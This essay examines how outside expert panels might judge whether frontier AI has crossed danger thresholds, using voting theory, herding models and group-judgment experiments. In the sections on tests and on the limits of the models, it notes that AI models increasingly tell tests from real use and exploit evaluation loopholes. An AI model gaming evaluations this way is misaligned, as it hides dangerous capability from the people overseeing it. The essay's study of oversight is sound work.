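# Failure modes of expert panels deciding whether AI capability has crossed a danger line

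## What the panel would decide and how it can fail

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test each new model for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score is fairly good evidence of safety, since a model that knows little biology cannot help much with the weapon. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, wrote that it could no longer rely on this evidence. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it no longer has a strong argument that the risk is low, but those tests alone cannot show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are already available by the time such a study ends.

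Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on whether training may continue. A panel of outside experts could make it instead. Medicine, climate science and nuclear power have relied on expert bodies for decades, and those bodies have shown good judgment but have also failed badly in some cases.

### Thresholds, triggers and judgment

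A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a stronger duty applies, such as halting training or adding safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy institute GovAI. The company now presents its strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone. Thresholds also have some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a California law, SB 53, allows fines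 of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, though exactly what counts as a violation is still unclear.

The simplest way to apply a threshold is a bright-line trigger, a rule that acts automatically when a measured score passes a fixed number. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples, both of which use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a former US executive order set a reporting line at 10²⁶. Anyone with the records can check such a rule, and nobody can reinterpret it when it has to be applied. Its weakness is that training computation doesn't capture every gain in ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*,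 found that these gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these lets a model compute for longer before it answers, and a count of training operations leaves out that extra computation.

The alternative is holistic judgment, in which people weigh all the evidence together and no single score is decisive. Some thresholds that look numerical also require it. Anthropic will treat its threshold for AI that automates AI research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain overall, then a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). That calculation is simple,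 but the company must also guess what pace it would have expected without much help from AI, and compare the current pace with that. It must also find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or more chips, explains a substantial part of the doubling.

In autumn 2026 well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the line. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation Anthropic's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations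 still leaned toward "not crossed". Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic was already over the line. Days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The disagreement was over what the figures measured and what had caused the speed-up; the gap between 1.97 and 2 is probably too small to explain it.

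### The case for a panel, and against it

Much of the case for a panel comes from the weaknesses of tests. Tests saturate when models pass nearly everything, and the scores then no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) ran into this again with Claude Opus 4.6, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Tests also cover only what their designers thought of. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A panel can at least consider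 evidence that no test suite contains, such as a strange incident, a trend across several models, or a specialist's suspicion that a test measures the wrong thing.

This argument supports using experts, but a company already employs plenty. The reason to bring in outsiders is trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more documents will not settle much. They add that other industries have given the public good reason to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate.

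The case against a panel is that discretion can bend. A fixed number is hard to talk down, whereas a panel under pressure can find reasons for the convenient answer. The wording of current thresholds would make this easy. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development, often with no clear statement of who holds a veto. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. (These scores measure what companies have written down, and practice may be better or worse.)

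*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how standards can slip gradually. Many companies compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people could do without AI. Each increase in risk then looks small, and a level that would once have seemed intolerable can come to seem normal. The paper also criticizes company thresholds for not specifying whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. A panel that adopted such a threshold could justify deciding either that a model had crossed it or that it had not.

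Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders may be unable to check a panel's reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The objection is serious, but it supports the case for bright-line triggers less than it seems. Somebody still has to choose the test and the number, and later notice when the test no longer works. Bright-line triggers therefore still involve discretion, but it comes in earlier, probably with fewer people watching. A better response is to discipline the judgment, for instance through structured elicitation, a set procedure for collecting experts' separate estimates and combining them. This leaves a record of what each expert thought before anyone could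 pressure them.

### Three jobs that expert bodies do

"Expert panel" covers several kinds of work, and evidence about one kind may not carry over to another.

Some panels advise on a single yes-or-no question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes advisory committees of outside experts, who hear the evidence on a drug or medical device and usually vote on a question the agency has set. This is the closest match in form to an AI threshold decision, because the committee considers one company's evidence about one product and gives one answer. But a drug does not change while the committee deliberates, and it stays off the market until the agency approves it, whereas AI training continues unless somebody stops it.

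Other bodies summarise published research, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body in which scientists assess the research on climate change and governments approve the summary line by line. A rough counterpart for AI is the report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, and made no policy recommendations. An AI panel would also have to reconcile scattered and conflicting evidence, but much of that evidence would be unpublished, and the panel would have to rule on a particular model within weeks, which the IPCC never has to do.

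Nuclear safety boards review whether a plant's operator is running it safely, and they return to the same operator for years. Like these boards, AI reviewers depend on the company for information, and the people who understand the technology have often worked in the industry. In METR's autumn assessment, for example, Anthropic opened its data to the reviewers and kept the right to redact what they published. The technologies are less alike, because a reactor's design stays much the same for decades, while Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

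### Two kinds of error

A panel can wrongly find that the threshold has not been crossed (a missed crossing) or that it has (a false alarm).

A missed crossing and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, and the difference affects how sure a panel ought to be before it acts. Suppose a missed crossing would do harm M, a false alarm would do harm F, and a panel member puts the probability of a crossing at p. Staying silent has an expected harm of p × M, and raising the alarm has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Raising the alarm has the lower expected harm when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If the two errors are equally harmful, the member should wait until a crossing is more likely than not. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful, any probability above 10% is enough. Whatever majority the voting rule requires, two members who agree about the model and both put the probability at 30% can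 therefore vote in opposite ways because they weigh the errors differently.

The usual reason to fear a missed crossing more than a false alarm is that it may be irreversible. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues observe that an AI-enabled biological weapon, or the loss of control over an AI system, might leave no chance to learn. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the developer must then do. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had passed a threshold, it put stronger safeguards in place in May 2025 as a precaution, at what it calls reasonable cost. If that was a false alarm, it did little harm. Halting training would be far more expensive, so a panel might sensibly ask for stronger evidence before ordering a halt than before ordering a filter.

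People disagree about whether a false alarm is worse than a missed or late detection partly because they expect different things to happen after a halt. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On that view, a false alarm can make the world less safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might reach advanced AI first and because the benefits are large. He still wants to slow down, and on 30 November he announced a delay in training the company's latest model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Cotra gives a reason to worry more about late detection. If AI speeds up AI research and the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation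 leads to superintelligence within a year, and a panel that noticed the crossing six months late would have used up half the time available.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Interests also differ, because the developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, while the harm from a missed crossing falls largely on everyone else. Experience may not settle when to act, because an alarm that prevents a disaster looks much like a false one afterwards.

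### Five ways a panel goes wrong

Groupthink is a cohesive group's tendency to suppress doubts so that it stays united. It can arise without outside pressure, as long as members value the group's good opinion.

Political appointment fails when the people who appoint the panel choose members for the answer they are likely to give, or dismiss members who give an unwelcome one. The panel may then deliberate well and still reach the conclusion its appointers chose in advance.

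Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. Shared careers and reliance on the companies' information can be enough to cause it, so bribery is rarely necessary.

A panel that has to give a single answer faces pressure toward consensus, and members who know they disagree settle for whatever everyone can sign. Herding, in which members go against their own assessment to follow those who voted or spoke earlier, can produce the same appearance of agreement.

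Delay means the panel answers too late to matter, perhaps after the developer has replaced the model. The harm depends on the default presumption, which is what happens if the panel is split, late or unable to meet. If training continues by default, a slow review of a dangerous model has the same effect as a missed crossing until the panel decides. If training stops by default, a slow review of a safe model has the same effect as a false alarm.

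## What models of voting and committees predict

Economists and political scientists have modeled several of these failures mathematically. Their models show which rules lead to which errors and what must be true of the experts for a rule to work, but they cannot show how often real panels fail.

### Nine experts and a vote

The oldest result is a theorem published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* sets out the theorem's two assumptions about the voters. Competence means that each voter is right more than half the time. Independence means that, once you know the true answer, learning that one voter got it wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong. If both assumptions hold, a majority is more likely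 to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three experts, 90% with nine and 97% with twenty-one.

Suppose the panel of nine declares a threshold crossed when at least k members vote "crossed". If the threshold has been crossed, each member votes that way with probability 0.7. The chance that exactly j members do so is the number of ways to pick j people from nine, times 0.7 to the power j, times 0.3 to the power 9 − j. For j = 5, that is 126 × 0.168 × 0.0081, or about 17%. Adding these chances for every j from k to nine gives the detection rate, the share of real crossings that the panel catches. The false-alarm rate is the same sum with 0.3 and 0.7 swapped, because each member has a 30% chance of voting "crossed" when the threshold has not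 been crossed.

| Votes needed for "crossed" (k) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 27.0% |
| 5 (simple majority) | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 73.0% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 46.3% | 0.4% |
| 9 (unanimity) | 4.0% | almost nil |

Requiring a consensus makes a panel much worse at detecting real crossings. If each of nine members is right 70% of the time, a panel that requires seven votes to declare a crossing misses more than half of all real ones. A panel that requires all nine votes misses 96%, because nine such members rarely all agree, while a single member deciding alone would miss 30%.

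The best k depends on how much harm a missed crossing does compared with a false alarm. Suppose the chance of a crossing is 50% before the vote, and a missed crossing does nine times the harm of a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.25 units with k = 4, 0.29 with k = 3, 0.49 with a simple majority, 2.4 with k = 7 and 4.3 with unanimity. In this example, a minority of four should therefore be enough to sound the alarm, but the rule for a real panel also has to allow for experts who are neither independent nor entirely frank.

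### Experts who share their errors

The judgments of an AI panel's members probably wouldn't be independent, because the members would mostly read the same evidence. If the company supplies one set of test results and the tests miss something, all nine experts can miss it too.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 therefore provide as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent experts.

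The formula is based on the variance of the experts' average estimate. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. A correlation of r between the estimates multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise. It approaches 1/r as n grows, so with a correlation of 0.3, a panel of any size is no more precise than about 3.3 independent experts. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

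This approximation assumes that experts give numerical estimates, that all the estimates are equally precise, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the panel takes a simple average. It also assumes that the experts have no shared bias. If all nine underestimate a model's capability by the same amount, averaging removes none of that error, and the formula doesn't account for it.

For yes-or-no votes it is only a rough guide, but a small variation on the example shows the same effect. Suppose that all nine experts rely on the same piece of evidence and vote alike in 30% of cases, and judge independently in the rest. Each expert is still right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two votes is 0.3. The simple majority is now right 84% of the time instead of 90%, and adding more experts cannot raise its accuracy above 91%.

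Shared evidence weakens unanimous verdicts much more. Starting from even odds, nine independent votes for "crossed" would make a crossing 99.95% likely. With the shared evidence, they make it only 73% likely, barely more than a single expert's vote would, because the most likely reason for all nine to agree is that they relied on the same information. Anyone who relies on a panel's unanimity therefore needs to know where its members got their information.

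### Voting under a unanimity rule

The table also assumes that each member votes as their own evidence suggests. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) examines what happens when jurors also consider how their vote affects the verdict.

Under a unanimity rule, a panel member's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight have all voted "crossed", since otherwise the motion fails anyway. A member whose own evidence points to "not crossed" should therefore decide how to vote by assuming that they have. If the others vote honestly, there are eight pieces of evidence for a crossing and one against. Starting from even odds, that makes a crossing 99.7% likely, so she should vote "crossed" despite her own evidence.

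But if every member reasoned this way, the votes would carry no information. In the model's equilibrium, no member could do better by changing only their own vote. If the two errors are equally harmful and a crossing starts out as likely as not, a member whose evidence points to "not crossed" votes "crossed" about 77% of the time. The panel then detects 52% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 20% of the other cases. It detects more crossings than it would with honest voting under unanimity, but a simple majority would detect more still and raise fewer false alarms. The higher false-alarm rate weakens the usual argument for unanimity, which is that it at least protects against false alarms. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury. In this example, the false-alarm rate is 14% with three members and 20% with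 nine.

An obvious objection is that jurors talk before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds a non-binding straw vote to the model. If jurors all want the same thing, they can reveal their evidence honestly in the straw vote and then agree on what it implies. Nobody then has a reason to vote strategically, and the voting rule hardly matters.

I take "who all want the same thing" to be the crux here.

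Members of an AI panel may well not report their views honestly. Two members who weigh missed crossings and false alarms differently will want to act at different probabilities that the line has been crossed, so each has a reason to slant their reports to sway the other. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, laboratory subjects often voted against their own evidence when verdicts had to be unanimous, although the group verdicts fitted the theory of strategic voting less well.

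### Speaking in turn

Discussion before a vote can prevent strategic voting, but if members speak one after another, later speakers may follow earlier ones and disregard their own evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with two restaurants, A and B. Public information slightly favours A, but most diners also have a private tip that B is better. The first diner has a tip for A and goes there. The second has a tip for B, but the two tips cancel out, so she follows the public information and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true of each later diner, so they all eat at A, even if all the tips together would have made it practically certain that B was better.

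*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often this goes wrong. An informational cascade starts when it is reasonable for someone to follow earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence. In a version with the nine experts, they speak in turn, each announces only a verdict, and the odds that the line has been crossed start out even.

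The first expert reports the verdict her evidence points to. If the second expert's evidence points the same way, he gives the same verdict. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both have said "crossed" and the third expert's evidence points the other way. The first verdict certainly reflects real evidence and the second probably does, so even after counting her own evidence she puts the probability of a crossing at 57% and says "crossed". The fourth expert knows she would have said this whatever her evidence, so he learns nothing from her verdict and also says "crossed" whatever his own evidence. If the first two experts disagree, the third decides as if nobody had spoken.

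The panel's majority is right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for independent votes and 70% for a single expert. Most of the benefit of having nine people is gone. And the result looks impressive from outside: in 79% of cases all nine experts agree, though a quarter of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. (The coin toss matters here. If the second expert always reports his own evidence, the panel is right 84% of the time.)

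The best objection to applying this model to real panels is probably that their members give reasons as well as verdicts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows that when people can see the evidence of those before them, the shared evidence keeps growing and a long enough sequence of people reaches the right answer, but it stops growing after a few people if they see only each other's actions. An AI panel would fall in between, since a member can circulate a test result but can't easily circulate a hunch from years of work with similar systems. A modest piece of new public information can also overturn a cascade, because everyone in it can work out how little evidence it rests on.

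Experts may also follow the group to protect their reputations. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models experts who care only about seeming well informed once the truth comes out. An expert who is right 70% of the time reports contrary evidence honestly only while the group's current belief lies between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, evidence against the group's view is more likely to be wrong than right, so she protects her reputation by claiming to have seen what everyone expected. If two experts speak honestly and agree, the group's belief moves from 50% to 84%, and later statements convey no information.

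Ottaviani and Sørensen find that having the weakest experts speak first often helps with this problem but isn't always the best order. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had its lesser judges speak first in capital cases so that their seniors could not overawe them. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, four experts are right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. The three weaker experts have evidence for one answer, which together outweighs the strongest expert's evidence for the other. If they speak from weakest to strongest, the first two agree, the third is no longer credible, and the fourth swings the decision to the wrong answer. Letting the strongest speak third and the 74% expert last gives the right answer.

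With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, there may be no speaking order that gets all of them to reveal their evidence. Once the first two agree, their combined evidence outweighs that of any one remaining expert, so each goes along, even if the last three all have evidence against the pair's view. Replacing a member with a more able one can worsen the panel's decision, because others may defer to the new member and withhold evidence the panel needed.

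Simultaneous reports solve the problem in this model if the panel starts from even odds. Each expert then reports honestly, and the panel of nine returns to 90% accuracy. But if the experts begin 85% confident that the threshold has not been crossed, they all report "not crossed", even when they report secretly and at the same time. If seven of the nine held evidence of a crossing, pooling the panel's evidence would raise the probability of a crossing to 92%, but their reports would not reveal that evidence. A finer scale than yes or no may not help much either, because in a more general version of the model, experts who care only about reputation still use just two messages.

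Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest having a few people speak openly until opinion is closer to even, then collecting the remaining opinions simultaneously. A speaker known to lean towards the unpopular answer can be useful during the open discussion, because she is willing to argue for it when a neutral expert would keep quiet. If she is too extreme, though, others learn nothing from her. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, examine whether experts herd in practice, using FDA committees.

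### Showing a united front

Experts still care about their reputations when they don't speak one after another. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members share their views simultaneously and then vote, while outsiders see only the decision and never learn whether it was right. Each member is either competent and always right, or incompetent and right half the time, but nobody knows which. An expert with a 40% chance of being competent is therefore right 70% of the time (0.4 plus half of 0.6), as in the running example.

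In Visser and Swank's model, competent members always agree, so visible disagreement shows that at least one member is incompetent. Every member, including whoever lost the argument, therefore gains from hiding it. Visser and Swank cite the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, where a former vice-chairman said that members should argue in meetings but "close ranks in public". Only 8% of votes on the committee's policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents. That fits the model, but it would also fit a committee whose members mostly agreed.

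The wish to look competent can change the decision too. Suppose a two-member committee should act only if both members favour it. If it acts, outsiders can infer that the two agreed, and they raise their estimate that each is competent from 40% to 48%. If it doesn't act, the two may have disagreed, and the estimate falls to 37%. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes act when they shouldn't. So on an AI panel that needs broad agreement to declare a crossing, concern for reputation could lead to false alarms. If members start out expecting a crossing and "not crossed" is the verdict that needs more agreement, the same concern could lead them to wrongly declare "not crossed". The effect disappears when a simple majority of the evidence is the right standard, because outsiders then infer the same average amount of agreement from either verdict.

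Visser and Swank partly disagree with Feddersen and Pesendorfer about the voting rule. If members cannot distort their evidence, unanimity is best, because it gives the decisive vote to the member who cares least about reputation. If they can distort it, there is a trade-off between hearing more honest reports and avoiding bias. In a committee of five, for example, two members might care little about their reputations and three a great deal. Under unanimity, the three exaggerate and the others ignore them, so the decision rests on two honest reports. Under majority rule, the three control the decision and report honestly to each other, so it rests on three reports but leans towards whatever makes the committee look good.

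Publishing transcripts may not be an effective remedy. Visser, Swank and Swank (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that members would respond by holding pre-meetings out of public view, and their case study of the Federal Reserve committee offers suggestive evidence for this. The theory may overstate how deliberately members act, since an experiment by Renes and Visser (2018) found only limited evidence that people consciously form united fronts.

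### Where the models fit AI badly

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the truth eventually comes out and that experts' reputations depend on it. An AI panel may never get that feedback, since a correct alarm can look like a false one afterwards. If the panel says "not crossed" and nothing terrible happens, it may have been right, or the model may have been dangerous and nobody misused it. Visser and Swank's model assumes that outsiders never learn the answer, which fits an AI panel better. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, study such committees further, including members' reputations among their colleagues. Without feedback an expert can't build a record of being right, and agreeing with respected colleagues may be the nearest substitute.

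The missing feedback also means that nobody can check the assumed 70%, and on a new kind of question the real figure could be below one half. Condorcet's theorem then implies that larger panels are more likely to be wrong. If each expert is right 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of nine is right 27% of the time, and the majority of a panel of twenty-one only 17%. Even careful experts could be wrong this often. AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an expert who trusts the test results could be wrong more often than someone who ignores them.

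A lower voting threshold can sometimes help a panel whose experts individually miss most crossings. Suppose each expert recognises a real crossing only 40% of the time but raises a false alarm only 10% of the time. A nine-member panel that decides by majority detects 27% of crossings. If three votes are enough, the panel detects 77%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The lower threshold works because each expert is four times as likely to vote "crossed" when the line has been crossed as when it hasn't.

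That remedy requires the experts' errors to be independent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in their review, *Jury Theorems*, that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. When experts read the same test results, their errors are at best independent given those results. But if the results are misleading, each expert is more likely to be wrong than right given them. A larger panel reading the same misleading results would only become more confident in the wrong answer.

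## Experiments on group judgment

Psychologists and economists have tested many of these predictions in the laboratory. They give groups a problem with a known answer, change one condition at a time and count the errors. Most of their subjects have been students, and few of the problems resemble a decision about a dangerous technology. But experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in the history of a real committee.

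### Agreeing with a wrong majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who judged alone almost never got it wrong. Asch then seated each participant among six to eight others who secretly worked for him and, in certain rounds, all named the same wrong line aloud. In those rounds his 123 participants gave a wrong answer 37% of the time.

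Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 Asch-type conformity experiments with 4,627 participants. On average, participants gave the wrong answer in 29% of the rounds in which the majority did, and in 25% in the experiments that followed Asch's procedure most closely. The average effect was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. Conformity in the American experiments has declined since the 1950s but has not disappeared. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. A conference paper of the same title also reports a field experiment that found conformity outside the laboratory.

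*Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68% of the answers in the critical rounds of Asch's experiment were independent and that some participants never conformed, though people often treat the result as a story about human weakness. A panel member who sees a plain error will probably speak up more often than not.

A panel judging AI capability will rarely be dealing with obvious errors. In the American experiments, Bond and Smith found more conformity when the majority's line was closer in length to the right one, which made the mistake harder to see. High stakes may not help. When Franzen and Mader paid for correct answers, errors fell from 33% to 25%. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 90 people tried to identify a suspect after hearing two others give the wrong answer. A cash reward roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task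 was hard. The evidence is thin, because the 90 people were spread over four conditions, but the result makes sense. Someone who badly wants to be right, but can't tell which answer is correct, has good reason to rely on other people's answers.

Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between experiments in which the majority would hear the participant's answer and those in which it wouldn't, although the answer was private in only 14 experiments. This may be because a secret ballot can't undo the influence of what members have already heard. Having members write down their answers before they hear anyone else's seems to work better. In an experiment by Deutsch and Gerard (1955), participants who did this made far fewer errors.

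### Evidence that only one member has

Asch's participants could all see the same lines. On a real panel, one member may have noticed an odd test result and another may know how a laboratory protocol fails in practice, and the panel needs both facts to reach the right answer. Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which each member's facts favour a poor option but all the facts together favour a better one.

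In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Subtracting each city's bad points from its good ones gave Eldoron a score of 6 and Myloria 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on those facts Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. A group that voted on first impressions would therefore choose Myloria unanimously.

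Stasser and Titus ran the first hidden-profile experiment in 1985 with groups of four. 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when the information was divided among them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information, a result cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

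A fact that five people know is more likely to come up in discussion than a fact only one person knows, partly because any of the five can mention it. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Talking more doesn't necessarily solve this. In a review of 72 studies summarised by the British Psychological Society, groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only one member had.

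Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* that Lu, Yuan and McLeod found a strong correlation (0.56) between how much of the unshared information a group brought out and how good its decision was. But an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, with 1,475 people in 281 groups, suggests that getting groups to share more has limits as a remedy. Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share what they knew, and others had a human or an AI facilitator who prompted quiet members and kept track of pros and cons. The AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the decisions.

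One explanation is that people judge new facts by the preference they have already formed. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would still fail if members shared every fact. They also describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) in which 61% of people solved the problem when they did not know other members' preferences, but only 28% did after seeing them. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they discussed the facts before their preferences, compared with 7% if they started with preferences, as a panel does when it opens by asking for each member's view.

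The researchers built each problem so that the widely known facts suggested the wrong answer. Because widely known facts suggest the right answer to many real questions, these figures do not show how often real panels fail.

### What survives of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis set out the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), largely from case studies of American foreign policy. One was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers approved despite private doubts. Janis argued that the risk of groupthink is greatest when a close-knit group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who makes his preference known, lacks a methodical procedure and is under stress. Its members then censor themselves, put pressure on doubters and mistake silence for agreement. They examine few alternatives and make no plan for failure.

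Case studies are a weak test of Janis's theory of groupthink, because a researcher who knows that a decision ended in disaster will tend to find the symptoms. The experiments reviewed in Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) support only parts of the theory. Leaders who push their own solution early tend to narrow the discussion, but cohesion, which Janis put at the centre of the theory, has no consistent harmful effect. A meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues (1994) suggests that cohesive groups tend to decide worse when personal liking holds them together and better when commitment to the task does.

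Familiarity between members can help a group. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when the important clues were divided among the members. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while acquaintances pooled what they knew.

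A group's norms appear to matter more than how close its members are. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) in which groups with a norm of critical thinking did better on a hidden profile than groups with a norm of consensus. Self-censorship and pressure on doubters are real, but they can also occur on a panel of strangers and aren't inevitable among old colleagues.

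### Stronger views after discussion

When members of a group lean one way before a discussion, they usually lean further that way afterwards, which psychologists call group polarisation. Isenberg (1986) reviewed the experiments and found support for two causes. Members hear new arguments, mostly for the side the group already favours, and they adjust their positions to compare favourably with other members. The new arguments had the larger effect.

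The shift also occurs among people who aren't students. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. When jurors rated how severely a company should be punished, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they awarded damages in dollars, discussion mostly raised the awards, and in 27% of juries the final award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

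Experts can be right to become more confident after talking to each other. Suppose three experts each start from even odds, each has independent evidence, and each puts the probability that a model has crossed the danger line at 70%. Their combined evidence makes a crossing about 93% likely. If all three relied on the same test, they should stay at 70%.

### Strategic voting in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory that a unanimity rule leads people to vote against their own evidence. Students in groups of three or six each drew a ball from a jar without knowing whether it was the red jar or the blue one. The ball matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. Each group then voted on which jar it had drawn from.

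When conviction required a unanimous vote, students whose ball pointed to "innocent" voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three, close to the 31% that theory predicts. In groups of six they did so 48% of the time, well below the predicted 65%. If students whose ball pointed to "guilty" always vote to convict, this lower rate in groups of six reduces the calculated chance of a wrongful conviction from 19% to 7% but raises the chance of a wrongful acquittal from 49% to 64%.

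Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. A panel that requires unanimity may therefore raise fewer false alarms than the models imply, but miss even more real crossings. When the groups held a straw vote first, most students revealed their evidence honestly, as Coughlan's model predicts for people who all want the same verdict.

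### Learning from other people's estimates

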